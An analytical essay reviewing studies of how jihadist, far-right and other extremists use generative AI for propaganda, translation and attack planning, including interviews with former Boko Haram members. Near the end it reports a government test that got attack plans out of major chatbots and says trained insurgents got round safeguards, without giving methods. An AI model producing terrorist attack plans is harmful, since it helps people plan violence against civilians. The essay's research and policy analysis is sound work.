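The best-known jihadist video is a news bulletin that summarises IS's claims of responsibility. ICCT's analysis describes it as an IS experiment with "what appears to be an AI-generated presenter." Yeo writes that IS has used "deepfake news anchors" in several languages. Neither names the outlet behind the programme, so it is unclear whether IS's official media or supporters made it. An invented presenter is not strictly a deepfake, because it impersonates no real person. The makers get the look of television news without a studio, and nobody has to show a face that the police might recognise.

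Cloned voices are harder to document. Nelu lists voice generators among the available tools but gives no example of an extremist using one. Extremists could use them to make a dead preacher deliver a new sermon or a leader speak a language he never learned. Unlike the presenter, these would be true deepfakes, and they would exploit the authority of someone followers already trust.

### Text and translation

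AI probably helps established movements least by producing new text, since jihadists and neo-Nazis have always had plenty to read. PET mentions a more modest use, simplifying difficult writings for people who would otherwise give up on them. In one documented case, the Singaporean boy, a supporter acting alone, had a chatbot draft his oath to IS, but such oaths are short and conventional, and he could have copied one from elsewhere.

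Translation matters more, because it used to depend on a few people with the right languages and plenty of time. Yeo's example is Aman Abdurrahman, the founder of the pro-IS Indonesian group Jamaah Ansharut Daulah. In prison in the early 2010s, Aman translated al-Qaeda and IS writings from Arabic into Indonesian, and his translations inspired many Indonesian radicals to pledge allegiance to IS. They were still in circulation a decade later, when a Malaysian, Radin Luqman, drew on them before attacking a police station in Johor. (Yeo dates that attack to May 2025 and calls Luqman self-radicalised. The article he cites has May 2024 in its title, and "family radicalisation" as well.)

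RSIS data on Halummu Media, an English-language outlet linked to IS, suggest the same bottleneck. Its output varies with the labour of finding and translating material. An outlet that had automated this work entirely would presumably publish more steadily, though someone would still have to choose what to translate.

In the early AI case, the IS supporter translated a leadership message from August 2023 that announced the death of one leader and named the next. According to Nelu, the AI tools produced an Arabic transcript and versions in Indonesian and English. Aman once did roughly the same work, but the supporter had none of his training. Yeo concludes that groups can now bypass translators like Aman and speak to their audiences directly. AI can replace Aman's labour, but he also made his name as an ideologue through those translations, and readers followed him as well as the texts. Some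 readers may trust a machine translation of the same sermon less because it has no such figure behind it.

AI translation would mostly save time for the IS branch that ICCT describes, which already worked in a dozen languages. It helps a lone supporter who reads only English much more, because he can now read material that nobody had translated into English and repost it to his friends.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

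All of these group and supporter cases except the Singaporean oath come from 2023 and 2024 accounts and are now early examples. Newer reports describe wider use but give few numbers. GIFCT (2025) gathered 40 researchers, officials and company representatives to review case studies for a policy brief on extremists and generative AI. Yeo cites a January 2025 study of white supremacists using generative AI to make neo-Nazi imagery and hateful memes about racial minorities and LGBTQ people, the same kind of material that the 2023 channel was sharing.

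Denmark's warning has become somewhat stronger. PET's 2026 national threat assessment, *Vurdering af terrortruslen mod Kongeriget Danmark*, lists AI among the general trends, together with bots, which are accounts that post and share automatically. PET writes that AI and bots allow individuals, including minors, to spread propaganda quickly and on a mass scale. It still treats coded language as a separate technique. It also gives the platforms a large share of the blame, because their algorithms favour extreme content and often show it to more users than extremists could reach by themselves.

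Europol, the EU's police agency, has been more emphatic. The security news site ThreatBeat headlined its story on Europol's 2025 terrorism report with "unprecedented levels" of AI-generated propaganda, though almost any level would have been unprecedented for such a new technology. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Europol had found criminals creating and editing propaganda with images and audio, including deepfakes, memes and GIFs, and that AI-powered bots had helped to boost recruitment. If those bots were talking with recruits, Yeo's statement that there is no evidence of organised chatbot use would need correcting, but they may only have been reposting material, which is what PET describes.

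Other researchers still describe extremists' use of AI in the same terms as in 2023. Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, say that terrorists "continue to experiment" with emerging technologies, including AI. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says AI is starting to change how extremists work, but that the full effects may take years to observe.

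## How serious the threat is

Bin Ali and colleagues assess the danger from AI only by saying that it "compounds the problem." In the heading for that part of the essay, they call digital platforms and AI "Multipliers of Extremist Knowing". Both phrases mean that AI worsens existing extremism, but they never say by how much. They give no probability of an attack that involves AI and no estimate of harm, and they don't compare AI with the social media platforms that share the heading. A government would respond very differently to a 1% increase in the threat than to a tenfold one. Their point that exposure alone does not make someone an extremist also suggests that even a large amount of AI propaganda might change little.

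The rating does not separate how many extremists use AI, whether it makes them more effective, and whether more violence follows. Using AI may not make extremists more effective, just as an insurance salesman may draft every email with a chatbot and sell no more insurance. A group that does become more efficient may spend the time it saves on posters rather than on violence. The count of 5,000 items measures use, but the concern in the commentary is violence.

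An earlier essay from the same institution, *The Use of AI in Terrorism* (August 2024) by RSIS Senior Fellow Asha Hemrajani, was more specific. It names three activities that AI could change: information operations (propaganda and other attempts to sway opinion), recruitment and financing. Hemrajani gives observed cases only for the first, including a study of 286 AI-made or AI-enhanced items that pro-IS accounts created or shared on four platforms. For recruitment, she cites an experiment in which a chatbot "recruited" the reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws. For financing, she describes how deepfakes could defeat a bank's identity checks and mentions several cases in which terrorists are suspected of using cryptocurrency, but she doesn't connect any of them to AI.

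The 2025 commentary leaves out financing, the most speculative of the three, and adds a theory about the people extremists target. Hemrajani quotes the head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency, who expected AI to make radicalisation "easier and faster", but she focuses mostly on what organisations do to their targets and says little about why a target would believe them. Neither essay discusses extremists using AI to plan attacks, the subject of most of the alarming evidence since then.

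### How many extremists use AI

Nobody knows how serious the threat is. The nearest thing to a rate comes from *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025), which appeared nine days after the commentary. David Wells, a security consultant who used to lead research at a UN counter-terrorism body, cites an analysis of British far-right groups and personalities on X, which found AI-generated content in about 2 per cent of their posts between January and May 2025. Unlike the count of 5,000 items, this figure is a proportion of a total. But it covers one ideology in one country on one platform, and it doesn't measure how much of what people saw was AI-generated.

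Wells also reviews the publicly known cases and concludes that extremists' adoption of generative AI has been "largely ad hoc and experimental". He finds AI propaganda more common on the far right than among jihadists. For him, the clearest sign of slow adoption is that extremists didn't keep up their experiments. The AI-generated news bulletins of early and mid-2024 attracted much attention but never became an established method, and older ways of making audio, video and pictures still dominate.

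Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, attribute those bulletins to IS supporters. They monitored IS's main chat server, searching its channels in five languages but not its private chats. A supporter circulated the first bulletin there after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. Other supporters then argued about whether Muslims could use a technology trained on disbelievers' data, and later versions blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a religious prohibition on depicting living beings. Broekaert and Clarke consider this typical, since IS's supporters usually try a new technology before its official media endorse it. They suspect that official outlets already use AI for images and translation, but they say they can't be certain, and their evidence comes partly from software that guesses whether a machine wrote a text.

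Hermawan (2026), in *AI-Powered Extremism*, reports little evidence that groups linked to IS or al-Qaeda have adopted AI extensively in Indonesia, the country Haziq Jani studies. He attributes this partly to the state of the groups, since the authorities have pursued Jamaah Ansharut Daulah hard and Jemaah Islamiyah, the al-Qaeda-linked network, has disbanded voluntarily. He also thinks that advanced AI tools are harder to access than social media and that AI companies' safety measures constrain sympathisers. He infers this explanation from what the groups can do, but if AI saves labour, a group that has lost most of its people has more reason to want it. Wells agrees that adoption is slow but would reject part of the explanation, since he observes that many of the tools are free and very easy to use.

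Jihadist media have been urging followers to catch up on AI. In June 2025 the English-language magazine of IS's Afghan branch told readers that learning about AI was a personal duty for every Muslim. Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, points out in Asia Times that jihadist ideologues often put defensive jihad in the same legal category. The publisher soon withdrew the "personal duty" label, reportedly after other jihadists ridiculed it, but kept the advice.

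The magazine's advice was tame and did not discuss attacks. Broekaert and Clarke found that it showed a shallow understanding of the technology, dealt largely with privacy, and at one point suggested asking a chatbot for business ideas such as a modest fashion label. Detection software classified the passage explaining why AI was no longer optional as AI-written. The advice is good evidence that the branch wants its supporters to use AI, but poor evidence that they do, since the magazine presumably told readers to learn about it because it thought most of them hadn't.

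Al-Qaeda's supporters have also published chatbot guides and promoted workshops, but Harmouch finds them more hesitant. Some argued online that relying on AI for religious research showed ignorance. One pro-al-Qaeda foundation published Arabic translations of Western strategic writing about AI, cyberwar and technological change in six instalments of a 2025 series, including two texts on whether AI could change the nature of war. She attributes the difference to temperament, with IS wanting a visible effect now and al-Qaeda expecting to win by outlasting its enemies. Her main sources are propaganda, guides and strategic writings, so she knows more about what the movements tell people than about what their fighters do.

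### Inside Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the group's main factions, one aligned with IS and the other its rival. Juelich's article *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published on 2 December 2026, dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026.

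Juelich's interviewees said both factions had set up specialist units to put questions to chatbots and turn the answers into advice for commanders. Foreign jihadists had come to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected leaders, and one session drew roughly 30 to 50 people. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed their questions up the chain of command and the answers came back down. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that AI use is "institutionalized through specialized units and internal training." The factions had adopted AI, whereas nearly everything Tech Against Terrorism found in 2023 was experimentation.

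These are recollections, without chat records to confirm them. Former members may exaggerate or misremember when a practice began, and 27 people who left an insurgency are not a random sample of it. But they came from two enemy factions, and people from both described dedicated units and outside trainers, which would be unlikely if one faction had invented the story.

A researcher watching social media would have seen none of this, because a unit that advises commanders in a forest camp has no reason to post about its work. Wells, Harmouch, and Broekaert and Clarke all rely heavily on what extremists publish or investigators disclose, so their methods easily detect propaganda but detect very little private use.

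### What extremists gain from it

Wells finds that extremists have gained little from generative AI so far. He sees no significant surge in extremist material online, and little evidence that AI-made propaganda reaches new kinds of people or affects its audience more strongly. He also looks at three violent incidents from the first half of 2025, in Las Vegas, New York and the Finnish town of Pirkkala, in which the attacker or suspect had reportedly used AI. As far as the public record shows, none of them got anything from AI they would have struggled to find elsewhere. At least two of the three incidents may not have been terrorism.

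Wells's most interesting argument compares terrorists with organised criminals, who took up generative AI quickly and have profited from it, above all in fraud. Since the tools plainly work for people with bad intentions, he asks why terrorists have been slower to adopt them. He doubts that they lack skills or resources, because the tools are cheap and simple. He doubts that platforms have blocked them, because platforms that fail to stop ordinary extremist content are unlikely to be stopping the AI-made kind. He also doubts that ageing hierarchies have kept them from seeing AI's value, because old hierarchical crime groups have adopted it without trouble. The remaining explanations are ideology, which criminals mostly don't have, and the possibility that terrorists are doing well enough already.

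Generative AI may help extremists less than fraudsters because extremists have to compete for attention. A fraudster who sends ten times as many convincing messages will probably steal more money, but an extremist who makes ten times as many posters still needs people to look at them. His rivals, his government and every advertiser can now make ten times as many too, so the supply of content has grown enormously while readers have no more time to look at it.

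Past fears about new weapons are also a reason for caution in judging the threat. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed that it had a serious operational capability. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with a few keystrokes, but researchers still cannot confidently attribute a single destructive cyber-attack to a terrorist organisation. Many terrorists in those years turned to knives and vehicles. Generative AI is cheap, widely available and easy to use, which makes it more like the technologies that terrorists did adopt. Terrorists therefore seem very likely to use chatbots for everyday tasks, but unlikely to use AI to design a plague.

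Juelich's interviewees reported gains, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Her study does not measure how much AI contributed, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Its contribution would be hard to measure because the foreigners who taught commanders to use chatbots belonged to networks that have long passed on weapons skills and battlefield tactics. A faction that improved after their visits may have done so for several reasons.

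The result of Wells's test, whether an attacker could have got the same help some other way, also depends on the attacker. A chatbot could be a minor convenience to a teenager in Finland, who has search engines, libraries and fast internet. It could help a commander in rural Nigeria much more, because he may have nobody to ask about a piece of captured equipment he doesn't recognise.

The threat depends on the kind of extremist as well as the place. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, compare jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists (including incels, men who blame women for their own lack of sexual partners), and nihilistic networks that often promote violence with no clear political cause. They call AI use "increasingly embedded" in violent extremism. All four types make AI images and videos, but for different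 purposes. In the first part of their series for VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, they describe jihadist pictures of lions and horsemen, which mean most to people who already know the symbolism. Extreme-right users put mass murderers into cute or ordinary scenes, often with the number of victims written across the picture. Some of these memes drew many thousands of engagements on TikTok.

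Czerwinsky and Macdonald studied material that extremists made, so their evidence of use is firm. Engagements show that people reacted, though some may have been disgusted. Their conclusion is still a problem for the 2025 commentary, in which Bin Ali and colleagues apply one theory to every ideology and give AI one rating for all of them. If the same tool strengthens a believer's devotion in one movement and turns murder into a joke in another, one rating is not enough. Nihilistic networks fit the theory especially badly, since many of them offer no truth to defend or final triumph to wait for.

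Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend that AI companies test their models against particular kinds of extremist, because general safeguards miss material that contains no obvious slogan or incitement. They also want AI companies and social media platforms to share warning signs with each other.

### Whether more violence follows

*Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that ICCT has counted at least eleven plots involving AI. It also cites *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, by Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber, which documents a significant increase during 2025.

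Wells had expected something like this. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, many of them young, and many now use them in place of a search engine. Would-be attackers will do the same, so AI will turn up in more investigations even if the number of attackers stays the same. Counting plots that involve AI therefore can't show whether AI is adding to the violence, just as counting plots that involve mobile phones couldn't show whether phones were. Researchers would need to know whether plots in general have become more frequent, more deadly or more likely to succeed, and would then have to rule out other causes.

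Individual cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. In April 2025 Austrian authorities arrested an 18-year-old IS sympathiser in Vienna. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. The chatbot may have brought him closer to an attack, or the logs may only record what he was already thinking. A car bombing in Delhi that November killed 11 people, and Indian investigators allege that an engineer working for the cell used both YouTube and ChatGPT for research. That doesn't establish whether the cell would have failed with YouTube alone.

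Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence that AI propaganda and translation have enlarged IS's audience, brought in recruits or led people to violence. But they warn that the small number of known plots reflects how little outsiders can see, and that small gains can still be deadly because a handful of new supporters may include one who attacks. They think it almost certain that more IS-inspired attackers will seek advice from chatbots. In their view, AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe, but likely attacks only moderately more severe. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, similarly argues that AI will not transform terrorism overnight and will more probably lower the barriers to things terrorists already do. This view is close to "compounds the problem", but it also explains how AI does so.

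Tests of chatbots are better evidence for the forecast than for the current threat. Juelich reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, got viable plans for terrorist attacks out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This shows that an attacker could obtain such plans, but not how many have tried or whether they could carry one out.

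Of the extremist groups using AI, Boko Haram is the most likely to have already killed more people because of it, since the group is fighting a war and its former members say they used AI before, during and after operations. But nobody has compared casualties with and without AI. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, though the group's use of AI has so far remained conventional.

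### Where the accounts contradict each other

Much of the disagreement disappears once each author's subject is clear. Wells writes mainly about propaganda and about lone attackers in rich countries. Hermawan writes about jihadist propaganda in Indonesia, where the groups are in poor shape, and Juelich about the military work of an insurgency. Extremists in Britain could be putting AI content in 2 per cent of their posts while commanders in Nigeria consult a chatbot every week. Hermawan's remark that safety measures hold sympathisers back is likewise compatible with Juelich's finding that trained users got round them, since an Indonesian teenager with a phone has no foreign instructor to call. (Her study doesn't assess whether the newest safeguards would have stopped them.)

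Some of the threat is real. Juelich says that analysts have "significantly underestimated" terrorists' adoption of AI, and the dates support her, because the training she describes began in 2023, well before Wells called adoption slow. Wells had suggested that groups in the regions worst affected by terrorism might be content to carry on without AI, but at least one of them was not.

Her findings also complicate the pattern that Broekaert and Clarke describe, in which supporters experiment and IS approves afterwards. In Nigeria, IS-linked operatives were teaching commanders in person, and by her interviewees' account they started about two years before the Afghan branch first told readers of its magazine to learn AI. The pattern may hold for propaganda, which supporters can make at home, but not for military uses, which an organisation has reason to control. Broekaert and Clarke were watching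 the chat server, where only the propaganda uses would be visible.

Wells and Juelich are closer on how effective AI has been for extremists than their tone suggests. Wells says that AI has not been transformative. Juelich calls it "a present and growing national security threat" but does not claim to have measured a transformative effect. They differ over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Wells warns policymakers not to overreact to isolated examples, while Juelich wants governments and AI companies to act before there are more of them.

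Neither of them tests whether AI helps to close a person's mind, which was Bin Ali and colleagues' main concern. Juelich's interviewees had already joined an armed group when they learned to use a chatbot. Heavy AI use in Boko Haram's camps would make that war more dangerous, but it wouldn't show whether AI makes a 17-year-old alone in Singapore more likely to be radicalised.
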